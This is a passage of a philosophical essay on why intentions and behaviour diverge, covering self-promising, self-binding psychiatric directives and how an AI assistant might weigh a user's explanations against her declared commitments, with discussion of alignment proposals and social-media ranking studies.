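The gap between intention and behaviour has several sources besides weakness of will. One is that people change their minds. In a 2007 study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was .60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and .27 among those whose intentions shifted. Intentions also predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, who may have less time and money to carry them out. Some of the gap comes from poor measurement. Jekauc and colleagues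 complain that researchers often ask about a general intention to exercise over the next six months and then count minutes of exercise in a single week.

They also warn against applying group figures to one person. A correlation across many people doesn't show whether Maya's own behaviour follows her intentions from week to week. She might exercise out of habit when she hardly intends to, or be prevented from exercising when she is determined to. Most of these participants were also answering a questionnaire, and no friend was going to ask them later whether they had followed through. People may keep declarations to friends more often than they act on intentions they report to a researcher, but these averages can't show whether they do.

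### If-then plans

McGeer's trainee pilot prepares for the moment when her judgement will be weakest. Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this, the implementation intention, in which a person decides in advance what she will do in a particular situation. Maya might decide, "If it is ten o'clock, I'll put my phone on the charger in the kitchen."

An early review of 94 tests, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found an average effect of 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals, which is medium to large. Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. The effect on behaviour was the lowest, at 0.27, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*. That article also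 reports an overall average of 0.36, which fell to 0.15 under one correction for journals' tendency to publish successful studies and to 0.35 under another.

In *Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change*, Crawshaw, Squires and colleagues reviewed 266 randomised trials with almost 370,000 participants. Plans for when and how to act had an effect of 0.37 on what people said they had done in the first month. Plans for dealing with obstacles had an effect of 0.19 in the first month and 0.33 between one and six months. Trials that measured behaviour objectively gave similar results, but there were fewer of them.

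If-then plans seem to help a little and to take almost no effort. Sheeran and colleagues found that they work better for people who are highly motivated to reach the goal, so a plan seems to support a commitment more than it replaces one. This favours McGeer's view that keeping one's word can take technique as well as conviction. It doesn't count against Moran's view, though, because when Maya decides about the charger, she is making up her mind about what to do at ten o'clock rather than having something imposed on her.

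### Committing oneself against the odds

Suppose Maya has read this research and has already given up on three earlier limits. She thinks she will probably break the new one too. She may therefore seem unable to declare it sincerely.

Anscombe's *Intention* considers a man who says, "I am going to bed at midnight." Anscombe thinks that "You won't, for I am going to stop you" contradicts him, but "You won't, for you never keep such resolutions" does not. The man's record bears on whether he will be in bed at midnight, but the person who means to stop him opposes his intention. In her starkest example of intending one thing and expecting another, a man is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, and is nevertheless determined not to. If she is right, Maya can be sincere too.

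A promise is harder to reconcile with such an expectation, because it invites someone else to count on the result. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić asks how anyone can responsibly promise or resolve to do something, such as give up smoking or stay married for life, when there is good evidence that she may well not do it. She seems to be ignoring the evidence if she believes she will succeed, but her promise seems insincere if she doesn't.

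Marušić's answer, roughly, is that the evidence shouldn't settle whether Maya will keep to an hour, because that is up to her. If she has good enough reasons to do it, she can decide to and rationally believe that she will. An onlooker has only the evidence to go on. If Maya treats her own future as an onlooker would, she makes the same mistake as Sartre's gambler, who tries to predict what he has to decide.

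Marušić's argument depends on whether the outcome is up to Maya. She can't promise to be asleep by midnight, though she can promise to be in bed with the light off. If she repeatedly fails, that can be a sign that something she thought was up to her isn't, or isn't without help. So even on his view, her record affects what she can sensibly promise and what else she has to do if she promises it. If she knows that she always gives in at eleven and still leaves the phone beside her pillow, her friends may wonder whether she has decided anything.

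Promising only to try would be safer for Maya, but it would commit her to much less, since she could scroll for three hours on Thursday and truthfully say that she had tried. It seems better for her to commit to the hour and tell anyone who will rely on her that she has failed three times before, giving them the facts without using them as an excuse in advance. Her sister can accept the promise and still arrange something else for Thursday night in case Maya breaks it.

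### Lying, failing and changing one's mind

On Thursday Maya spends three hours on her phone. Assuming nobody tricked her into the declaration, there are at least three conclusions her friends might draw.

She may have been insincere, saying she would keep to an hour only so that they would stop nagging her. In that case she misled them on Monday, and would have done so even if she had happened to stay under the limit. Thursday's three hours are weak evidence of insincerity. A message from Monday morning in which she arranges to watch films on her phone all Thursday evening would be much stronger evidence.

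The declaration may also have been sincere but ineffective. Maya meant the limit she declared on Monday and still means it on Friday, when she is annoyed with herself and moves the charger to the kitchen. She told her friends the truth about her intention, so calling her a liar would be unfair. They can still blame her for breaking her word and expect less of her next limit.

She may also have withdrawn the declaration. If she decided on Wednesday that the limit was pointless, on Thursday she wasn't failing to do what she intended, because she no longer intended it. Her declaration was sincere when she made it. If someone was relying on it, she should have told them she had changed her mind, and may have needed their agreement. But withdrawal is a convenient excuse. If she concludes only on Friday morning that she gave up the limit on Wednesday, she is explaining her past behaviour and may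 be confabulating.

Researchers who count failed intentions can't easily separate these cases. The 46 per cent may include a participant who ticked "I intend to exercise" to please the experimenter, one who overslept and one who took up painting instead. The study of stable and shifting intentions suggests that changes of mind account for a good part of the gap, but it doesn't show which explanation fits a particular person.

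The parent who works late is a hard case because the verdict can change over time. After the first late night, his wife has every reason to think he meant what he said and failed to live up to it. After the thirtieth, she can still think so if he has asked for different hours or handed over a project. But if he has turned down every practical suggestion and says again that the children come first, she may reasonably suspect that he has given up the plan without telling her, or perhaps without admitting it to himself.

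## When an earlier declaration and a present wish conflict, which one binds?

If the parent who works late told his wife that he no longer puts the children first, she could stop wondering whether he had given up his plan. But she might also ask what the plan had been worth if he could end it just by saying so.

Thomas Hobbes would have said that a declaration made only to oneself does not bind. In his view, a sovereign who can repeal any law he dislikes is not really subject to the law, and similarly "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* credits the modern version of this argument to the philosopher Marcus Singer.

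Premise 1: If a person owes something to herself, she has a right against herself.

Premise 2: Anyone who has a right can give it up, and so release whoever owes her something.

Premise 3: Nobody can release herself from an obligation.

Conclusion: Nobody owes anything to herself.

Singer thought that someone who "promises herself" to do something is only expressing her resolve. Followers of Kant usually reply that people have some duties to themselves that they can't waive, such as a duty of self-respect. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that Maya's one-hour limit binds her, because she can waive it.

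It seems better to reject premise 3. If Maya owes her sister five pounds, her sister can let her off, but Maya owes the money until her sister does so. In the same way, Maya's limit could bind her until she gives it up. The philosopher Allen Habib, whose view appears in the Prindle Institute's *New Year's Resolutions and The Problem of Self-Promising*, thinks the possibility of release makes promises more useful because people can make more flexible arrangements.

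If Maya overruns on Thursday without having reconsidered her commitment, she has broken it, even though she was free to end it. But she is both the person who wants to be released and the person who can agree to it, and at eleven o'clock at night she is likely to agree. A promise to her sister is safer, since only her sister can release her from it.

### Changing one's mind, giving in and losing capacity

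Suppose Maya's sister moves to Australia and can talk only late in the evening. If Maya thinks it over and raises her limit to two hours, the old limit no longer binds her.

If Maya still thinks an hour is right but keeps scrolling, her wish to scroll conflicts with her present judgement as well as with Monday's declaration. A friend who reminds her of the limit is therefore supporting what she thinks now as well as what she said then. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, calls this kind of lapse weakness. He distinguishes it from incontinence, in which a person concludes that she ought to do something but never forms the intention to do it. A smoker who agrees that she should quit, but hasn't decided to, has made no commitment that her friends could remind her of.

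A person can also lose the capacity to decide. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe mental capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. Someone may lack it during a severe manic episode and regain it afterwards. A bad decision doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity, because people with full capacity also make bad decisions.

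Temptation is harder to classify when it changes what a person thinks best, but only for as long as it lasts.

### The no-regret condition

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines a diner who has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil her work afterwards. Midway through dinner, she briefly thinks a second glass would be better, just this once. She hasn't dropped her policy, since she still prefers one glass at every dinner to two at every dinner.

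She will take the second glass night after night if she goes by what she thinks best at that moment. But if she goes by what she thought best when she adopted the policy, she seems to decide nothing at the table, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare compare her to a machine locked into its plan.

Bratman looks for a position in between. People have limited time and attention, so they need plans that they don't keep reopening, and a policy should stand unless something counts against it. A present judgement that another option is better is normally enough to override the policy, and he calls ignoring such a judgement "policy worship". But it is not enough if the diner knows that she would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad if she had refused it. According to his no-regret condition, a person can reasonably stick to an intention in the face of temptation if she would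 eventually be glad she kept it and would regret dropping it. He thinks her future view matters now because people who make plans normally identify with how they will see things later.

Hinchman tests this condition on a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a day or two. If she forms the intention, she will have the money by morning, whether or not she drinks the toxin. Most philosophers think she can't form the intention, because she can see that by noon she will have no reason to drink. The no-regret condition gives the same result, since she would regret drinking the toxin and wouldn't regret leaving it.

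Hinchman then adds to the example that she has an important lecture to give that afternoon. If she reopened the question at noon, she would lose preparation time, which matters more to her than avoiding the illness. Now she wouldn't regret drinking, because she would have kept her mind on the lecture, and she would regret anything that made her stop and reconsider. She satisfies both parts of the condition, but Hinchman thinks she still can't intend to drink. She would escape regret only because she had avoided reconsidering, and almost any other act that let her avoid it would have worked just as well.

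In Hinchman's theory, a person who carries out an intention without reconsidering her reasons is trusting the earlier self who formed it, though she would stop if she noticed signs that this earlier self was unreliable. She can form an intention only if she doesn't expect to have good grounds for regretting that trust. Hinchman calls such regret "trust regret" and distinguishes it from regretting the act. A woman whose firm went bankrupt may be sorry she took the job and still think she was right to rely on her decision to take it. The title of Hinchman (2017), *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, expresses the bafflement of someone who thinks she was wrong to rely on her decision.

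The counterexample depends on what a strange character could intend in a strange situation, and Hinchman had earlier judged the case the other way. But his theory gives Maya better questions to ask at eleven o'clock than whether she will be sorry tomorrow. She can ask whether she was in a good position to decide on Monday, and whether she has since learned anything that should change her decision. If she was in a good position and has learned nothing of that kind, she has reason to keep to an hour without debating it again.

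Neither theory justifies Maya's flatmate in taking the phone away. Bratman and Hinchman explain how Maya can reasonably treat her own earlier decision, but anyone who wants to enforce it against her needs a further justification.

### The Russian nobleman

Both theories rely on a later self who looks back and judges. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), a young man makes a plan because he distrusts his later self.

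A nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

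Regret can't settle what she should do. The older man will be glad if he keeps the land and sorry if he doesn't, so the young man's plan fails Bratman's condition. Hinchman counts only fair regret, so the young man could dismiss his later regret in advance as unfair. But the older man would call it fair, and nobody is in a neutral position to judge between them.

Parfit starts from the common view that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes may not be able to release her by begging, because addiction clouds his judgement. The Russian's judgement is not clouded, so his wife can think herself still bound only if the man who asks for release is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

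Parfit thinks this makes sense on a view like Locke's, because the psychological connections that make up a person's identity can be stronger or weaker. She may then see her middle-aged husband as a later self of the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Parfit claims only that this view of identity makes her belief more plausible.

His argument may explain the wife's loyalty, but it doesn't give the young man authority over the older one. Parfit himself finds it plausible that a person can bind his present self but not his later selves, just as he can't bind other people. If the two men are different selves, the young man was giving away an inheritance that would belong to somebody else, and if they are the same, the older man can release his wife from her promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Schofield uses the case as an example of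 how someone can wrong himself by restricting his own future choices.

The young man would have been in a stronger position if he had already owned the land and given it away. The peasants would then have had a right to it, and he couldn't have recovered it by changing his mind.

### Asking for treatment in advance

The wife has no reason to think that her husband is ill, but doctors face a similar conflict with patients who are ill and have written a self-binding directive. A person writes this document while well, to request hospital admission or treatment that she expects to refuse in a future crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. It suits illnesses such as bipolar disorder, in which people lose decision-making capacity only temporarily.

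The person writing the directive describes the signs that should trigger it, such as sleeplessness or reckless spending, and says which treatments she wants. She can choose signs that appear before she would meet the usual legal criteria for compulsory treatment. But other people have to judge whether the signs are present and whether she has lost capacity.

Scholten and colleagues compare how three legal systems handle a conflict between a person's earlier directive about treatment and her present wishes. In the Netherlands, which has had specific legislation since 2008, an independent doctor must assess the writer's capacity, and the writer must state how long compulsory treatment may last and when it has to stop. Official authorisation can take more than four weeks, although a crisis can develop in days. In Germany, doctors can't treat a person against her current wishes unless she also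 meets the ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment. In England and Wales, a directive counts only as a request, and two doctors and a specialist social worker must agree before a hospital can admit her against her will.

The Mental Health Act 2025 requires English and Welsh health bodies to arrange help for people who want to write an "advance choice document" (under the heading *Help and information for patients*). People must have capacity when they write the document, which covers decisions that arise when they lack it. In its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, Camden Council says it does not expect substantial changes under the Act before 2027.

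### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it.

The researchers then analysed written reasons from 565 of them. Among the 463 supporters, 89 per cent said illness distorts their thinking, and only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as making sure they got treatment. They typically described a definite switch from one state to another. Of the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, for example that the document would go out of date. Forty per cent said their thinking when ill could still be valid, and the same proportion objected that self-binding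 was disrespectful or violated their rights. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic and found it productive, but didn't expect to persuade any psychiatrist to leave it untreated.

This is strong support, but the sample was far from representative. Only 5.61 per cent of the 20,134 people on the list completed a questionnaire, counting carers, and those interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to reply. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it didn't mention detention or force. However, supporters do seem to have understood what self-binding could involve. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, found in the same survey that interest in self-binding was associated with having experienced compulsory treatment and with trust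 in mental health services.

Surveys can't easily capture both sides of the conflict, because most people presumably answer them when well. For *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) therefore followed one woman, whom they call Jessica, before, during and after a crisis. In 2021 she wrote a directive asking doctors to admit her if she became "psychotically manic". She said they should follow it even if she objected, because it came from "me being my best friend".

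When she later became manic, she rejected the document and said she had been depressed when she wrote it. This was partly true, as the clinicians had noticed her low mood during drafting, but they had postponed the work until she recovered. The document recorded her recovery and included a consultant's assessment of her capacity. The hospital detained her, and almost a year later, when she was well, she again endorsed her original wishes. She kept the self-binding part but asked that in future nobody call the police to her home unless necessary.

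Jessica's approval before and after is better evidence than approval at either time alone. But hers is only one case, and the researchers chose it partly because it illustrated self-binding clearly. Only two of the 13 or more professionals she dealt with in the crisis reported using her document, and they detained her under ordinary mental health law, so we can't tell whether the outcome would have been different without it.

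Dutch patients and clinicians also describe difficulty in telling when a directive should take effect. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people, including seven patients who had legally enforceable directives. One patient's directive allowed for a little excitement, but she said it was hard to tell where normal excitement ended and mania began. Another said that professionals had dismissed her sister's warning, which proved right within weeks.

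### When the past has the better claim

Jessica's directive had more authority than her later objections for four reasons. She had capacity when she wrote it, and had learned from earlier episodes what mania did to her. She foresaw that she would object and said what doctors should do about it. By the time she objected, she had lost capacity, and there was evidence of this apart from the objection itself. The loss was also temporary, so she would later be able to judge the result and rewrite the directive.

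Evidence that a patient has lost capacity has to be independent of the patient's objection. If doctors could treat a refusal as proof that the patient was too ill to refuse, they could enforce any directive. Jessica made this less likely by describing beforehand how she talks and behaves when she has lost capacity.

The young Russian also had capacity and foresaw the disagreement. But his older self still has capacity, and will probably never return to his youthful views. For the same reason, if Maya gives her flatmate the phone at ten and demands it back at eleven, he should give it back. He may first remind her of what she said on Monday, as she would presumably want him to.

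Some people think the present wish should prevail even when the person lacks capacity. The patient refusing treatment is the one who will undergo it, and when she wrote the directive she could not know exactly what this crisis would be like. Doctors and relatives are the ones who enforce the directive, and they may have their own reasons for wanting her to be quieter. One respondent to the British survey described her family as very controlling and feared what they might do with such a document. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for an end to involuntary treatment and to the assessment of mental capacity, which it considers discriminatory.

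Later gratitude doesn't fully answer these objections. The older Russian would be grateful to his wife if she broke her promise, but his gratitude wouldn't prove she was right to break it. A patient may likewise approve of her treatment partly because it changed how she sees things. Jessica's gratitude carries more weight because it matches what she said beforehand.

The arguments for following the present wish are convincing for anyone who still has capacity. They are weaker for someone who has lost it, because doctors who follow her refusal are overruling her earlier decision. If Jessica's doctors had sent her home, they would have set aside a decision she had made carefully, and she would have had to live with the consequences once she was well. The UN committee also supports people's right to plan ahead, and that right would be of little use to Jessica if doctors had to ignore her plan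 as soon as she objected.

If there is real doubt about whether a patient has lost capacity, her refusal should prevail, since otherwise doctors might detain someone who has changed her mind. As a result, doctors will sometimes act too late to prevent the harm she feared. Even when they are right to follow her directive on admission because she is too ill to decide about it, she may still be able to decide who should look after her children that night.

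## Which kind of authority should an AI give to what a person says?

Doctors who follow a patient's directive on admission, but let her choose who looks after her children, give different weight to different things she says. An AI assistant has to do the same, with lower stakes but far more often. Suppose Maya has an assistant that can see her screen-time records, send reminders and change her phone's settings. She tells it, as she told her friends, that she kept scrolling last night because she was stressed, and that she is cutting her phone use to an hour a day. The assistant's designers have to decide what it should do with each statement.

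### Three designs

Designers could treat everything Maya says as data about hidden preferences. Social media feeds already work much like this, though they rely on behaviour more than words. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. If designers added Maya's words to such data, the assistant would weigh one sentence she said at breakfast against months of evenings when she scrolled for three hours, and would probably conclude that she wants to scroll. This design never takes a confabulation at face value, but it also gives Maya no way to settle anything by saying so, because it treats her resolution as only weak evidence of what she wants.

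They could instead make the assistant defer to everything she says. It would then respect her limit, but it would also accept her explanation that stress caused the scrolling, and might suggest breathing exercises every evening while the feed kept reloading. If she said at eleven o'clock that she had never set a limit, it would have to accept that too, even though it had logged the limit when she set it.

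The remaining option is for the assistant to sort statements by kind. It gives evidential authority to a causal report, such as Maya's explanation of last night, and treats it as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. It gives agential authority to a declaration of commitment, such as her limit, and treats it as setting an aim, provided that the matter is hers to settle and she has not withdrawn the commitment.

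### Maya's explanation as evidence

How much should the assistant learn from Maya's remark about stress? Suppose, with invented figures, that it starts with a probability of 0.30 that stress was the cause. If stress was the cause, there is a chance of 0.80 that Maya will cite it. If it wasn't, there is still a chance of 0.50, because people readily blame stress for a bad evening. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that stress was the cause, given that she cited it:

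(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.24 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.41

In a hundred such evenings, stress would cause Maya's scrolling on 30, and she would say so on 24 of them. She would also blame stress for it on 35 of the other 70, so she would be right on 24 of the 59 evenings when she blamed stress. Her remark should make the assistant consider stress a more likely cause than before, but something else is still more likely.

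The flatmate's observation that Maya scrolls until one in the morning after good and bad days alike could outweigh Maya's remark. If that pattern is half as likely when stress is the cause as when it isn't, the probability that stress is the cause falls to about 0.26, lower than before Maya spoke. The assistant could also suggest an experiment, such as turning off the feed's automatic reloading for a week.

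The weight of a report should depend on its subject. People choosing homes described their own priorities quite accurately, so if Maya says she chose a flat because of the size of its kitchen, the assistant might put the chance that she would say this if it weren't true at 0.10 instead of 0.50. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.77 that the kitchen's size was her reason.

### Her limit as a forecast and an aim

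Maya's declaration has two functions. First, it is evidence about what she will do, and the assistant can use it the way it uses her remark about stress. Since she has broken three earlier limits, the assistant might estimate her chance of staying under an hour tomorrow at 0.15 before she speaks and 0.25 afterwards. If her sister asks, with Maya's permission, whether Maya is likely to be asleep by midnight, the assistant should answer from this forecast.

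Maya's declaration also gives the assistant a standard for judging its help. Suppose a reminder would raise her chance of keeping to an hour from 0.25 to 0.35, and stopping the feed from reloading would raise it to 0.50. Stopping the feed is better help by that standard. An assistant scored on how well it predicts and serves her usual behaviour would instead do best by lining up three hours of videos, since that is what she will probably watch.

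A lower forecast would not change the assistant's aim. If her chance of succeeding without help were 0.05, the assistant would have more reason to tell her that a reminder is unlikely to work and to suggest something stronger. She might then choose a limit of two hours, but the assistant shouldn't set one for her just because it expects her to fail.

Locking the phone after an hour might raise the chance to 0.95, which would make it the best option if only that chance mattered. But Maya has declared an aim and has not agreed to every means of reaching it. The assistant can offer the lock and let her decide.

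A defender of the evidence-only design could object that it can represent all this if the assistant assigns a high probability to the hypothesis that Maya prefers evenings under an hour and treats her declaration as strong evidence for it. The two designs would behave alike on the first evening, but differently after a week of failures. Each three-hour evening is a reason to think that Maya never wanted the limit under the evidence-only design, while the sorting design only lowers the forecast that she will keep to it. An assistant with the sorting design needs some further sign of insincerity or a change of mind before it doubts her aim. After thirty failures it may well have such a sign, as the wife of the parent who works late did, and it should then ask Maya whether she still wants the limit.

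### Mixed statements and when to ask

Much of what people tell an assistant combines a claim about themselves with an instruction, so the assistant has to take the sentence apart.

| What Maya says | What counts only as evidence | What she settles |
|---|---|---|
| "News keeps me awake, so none after nine" | News keeps her awake | No news after nine |
| "I never read gossip, so leave it out" | She never reads gossip | The assistant leaves out gossip |
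| "My brother's messages wake me up, so mute him at night" | His messages wake her | The assistant mutes him at night |
| "I'll probably be up late on Friday" | She will be up late on Friday | Nothing |

Even if records show that Maya reads gossip every night, the assistant should leave it out. Her mistake about her habits doesn't cancel the instruction, and may even explain why she needs it. But if her brother's messages all arrive in the afternoon, the instruction rests on a false belief that she would probably want corrected. The assistant should follow the instruction, tell her when the messages arrive, and let her decide whether to keep it.

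Sometimes an AI can't tell a resolution from a forecast without more information. "I'll be under an hour a day this week" may be a resolution, or a forecast by someone whose charger is broken. Asking makes sense if the two readings call for different actions and acting on the wrong one would be worse than the interruption. Suppose there is a one in five chance that Maya was only forecasting, and a week of unwanted reminders would waste ten minutes of her time. Assuming she had made a resolution would waste two minutes on average, while a question takes ten seconds.

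The wording of the question also matters. Maya can answer "Shall I remind you when you reach an hour?" by making up her mind, whereas "Did you really mean that?" prompts her to inspect herself, which people do unreliably.

### Proposals that rely on reflection

Several recent proposals also try to give a person's considered view more weight than her clicks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews someone and then judges an AI agent's conduct by her standards. In their main study, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples and said whether it was behaving respectfully. The agent shared a grid with three others, each with its own orchard.

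The system showed each participant a few varied examples and asked for comments. A language model then guessed which features had mattered to her and suggested others to consider. After she replied, the system asked about the example it was least certain how to classify. A language model then used the whole conversation as instructions for labelling new examples. These labels can act as a reward, the score that an AI agent learns to increase during training.

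The labels matched the participants' own labels 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective exchange. Both figures are adjusted so that guessing would score 50. A second study asked nine people what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid harming somebody, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent.

The conversations were clearly informative, but they were not always the best source. In the driving study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's own verdicts reached 79 per cent. The same kind of network reached only 59 per cent in the apple study. Talking seems most useful when there are few examples to learn from and people disagree about what a word such as "respectful" means. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than current ones, so the absolute figures are probably out of date.

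Agreement with a participant's later verdicts measures how well a conversation predicts her judgments, which is not quite the same as whether it captures what she stands for. If she said that respect means staying out of other people's orchards, then approved of an agent that had trespassed, holding her to her definition would make the system less accurate by this measure. But she may have misapplied her own standard when she approved.

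In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems need a better way to record values. A ranking of preferences can't distinguish someone who puts her career first out of ambition from someone who does so under social pressure. Plain text can be too vague, since an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't tell a system whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record how values are structured, what justifies them and what would count as improving on them. One method they describe represents a value by what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice.

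For Maya, such a model might record that the hour limit protects her sleep and her time with friends. If her sister moved to Australia and could talk only in the evening, the assistant could then suggest not counting their calls toward the hour. With only the number on the fridge, it would have no basis for that suggestion. But somebody has to decide what qualifies as a value, which is a danger because some of these methods exclude aims that are merely means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. A screen-time limit is also such a means, so a system that recorded only values could lose the commitment. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

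### Endorsement after the event

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use reflection to limit what a system may do. They start from the observation that AI systems change what people want, so that satisfying people's wants can't be the only test. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's wellbeing but may use only those policies that meet certain constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement, which they write, in slightly simplified notation, as

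D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens over some period, including what the system does, how it presents the options, and how the person's beliefs and preferences change. θ_T represents her preferences at the end of the period. D measures how dissatisfied she would be looking back with those preferences, or how much she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

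Suppose ε is 0.2. After a month of spending three hours an evening on the feed, Maya looks back with a dissatisfaction of 0.6, so the policy that produced those evenings fails. But after two years of the same feed, she may come to love it and forget what she used to do in the evenings. Her dissatisfaction might then be only 0.1, and the policy would pass.

Kanwal and Tran add another constraint to prevent this. They cap how far the person's expected preferences under the system can differ from those she would have developed under some baseline policy, both at each step and in total. With a tight enough cap, the feed could not have changed Maya so much. But the cap could also block help that she asked for. If she wants to lose her taste for scrolling and the assistant helps her do it, her preferences will also end up far from where they would have been. Designers could avoid this by choosing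 a different baseline, such as what a good friend would have done. Kanwal and Tran allow this, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for educational systems, but designers still have to choose the baseline themselves because the formula doesn't specify one.

Retrospective endorsement also differs from a declaration made beforehand. The assistant can act on Maya's limit on the evening she declares it, but it has to predict her verdict at the end of the month, and a policy based on that prediction gives authority to the model's forecast instead of to Maya. Her verdict can also conflict with her declaration even if the declaration had no fault. She might keep to her hour, miss a friend's last-minute invitation because of it, and regret it. Or she might be glad of an evening she never chose. Asking her afterwards is a good way to find out whether the help was welcome, and she may revise her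 limit in light of her answer, but the answer doesn't tell the assistant what she had decided at the time.

### What developers' guidelines say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also appeals to reflection. It says that people may acceptably rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the constitution treats the case differently if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities.

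This is close to the sorting rule, since what a person has said about her aims replaces a guess about what she would say. But the guidelines also let Claude act on a reasonable inference that relying on Claude isn't in someone's interest. So either a person's declaration or Claude's own judgement can change what counts as help.

Other passages limit that judgement. Under the guidelines, Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should still try to fix it her way. It should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. These passages don't distinguish a user's explanations of her behaviour from her commitments, so a model could follow them and still take Maya's word about stress.

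OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of that document, OpenAI says its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and try to understand their goals and clarify uncertain details. This supports asking Maya what she meant, but is less useful once she has answered and then behaves differently.

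### Is behaviour the better guide?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, and some recent evidence supports this. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One version of the agent received a participant's choices, and another received her instructions. The researchers then checked both versions against 13 more of her choices.

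Across 267 participants, the agent that had seen their past choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of their later choices, and the agent with their instructions predicted 71 per cent. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as the one with the instructions. When asked which agent should act for them, participants picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. The instructions seem to have done worse largely because of how participants wrote them, since instructions written by an AI in the same setting did about as well as the choices.

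On average, then, behaviour is slightly better for forecasting, although about a quarter of the participants conveyed their preferences better in writing. This is consistent with the sorting rule, under which the assistant already forecasts Maya's evenings largely from her record. But the experiment can't show that choices are the better guide to a person's aims, because it used later choices to measure success.

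This matters most for the participants whose choices were hardest to predict from their instructions. They often showed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. For example, someone may choose a guaranteed prize over a larger but only probable one, then switch to the larger prize when the chances of both shrink by the same factor. Standard theory treats this as inconsistent. A participant who wrote "always go for the higher average" and then switched in this way may have described herself badly, or she may have stated the rule she wanted the agent to follow because she knew she wouldn't follow it herself. The match rate counts both as failures of the instructions.

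Ellis and Huang ran their analysis with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and got similar results when they repeated it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when a participant's instructions and choices conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. So models in use this year already differed in how much authority they gave to a person's word.

Studies of social media show more clearly what gets lost when a system relies on behaviour alone. Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher. The political tweets it selected were much angrier than those in the recent set, and users rated them 0.18 standard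 deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses the tweets.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan. But this was almost entirely because the ranking dropped tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The pool held only about twenty tweets per user, so a real feed might do better. Even so, a user who answers "yes" to a tweet is saying that she likes that sort of tweet. She may also want to understand people she disagrees with, but the researchers didn't ask her about that.

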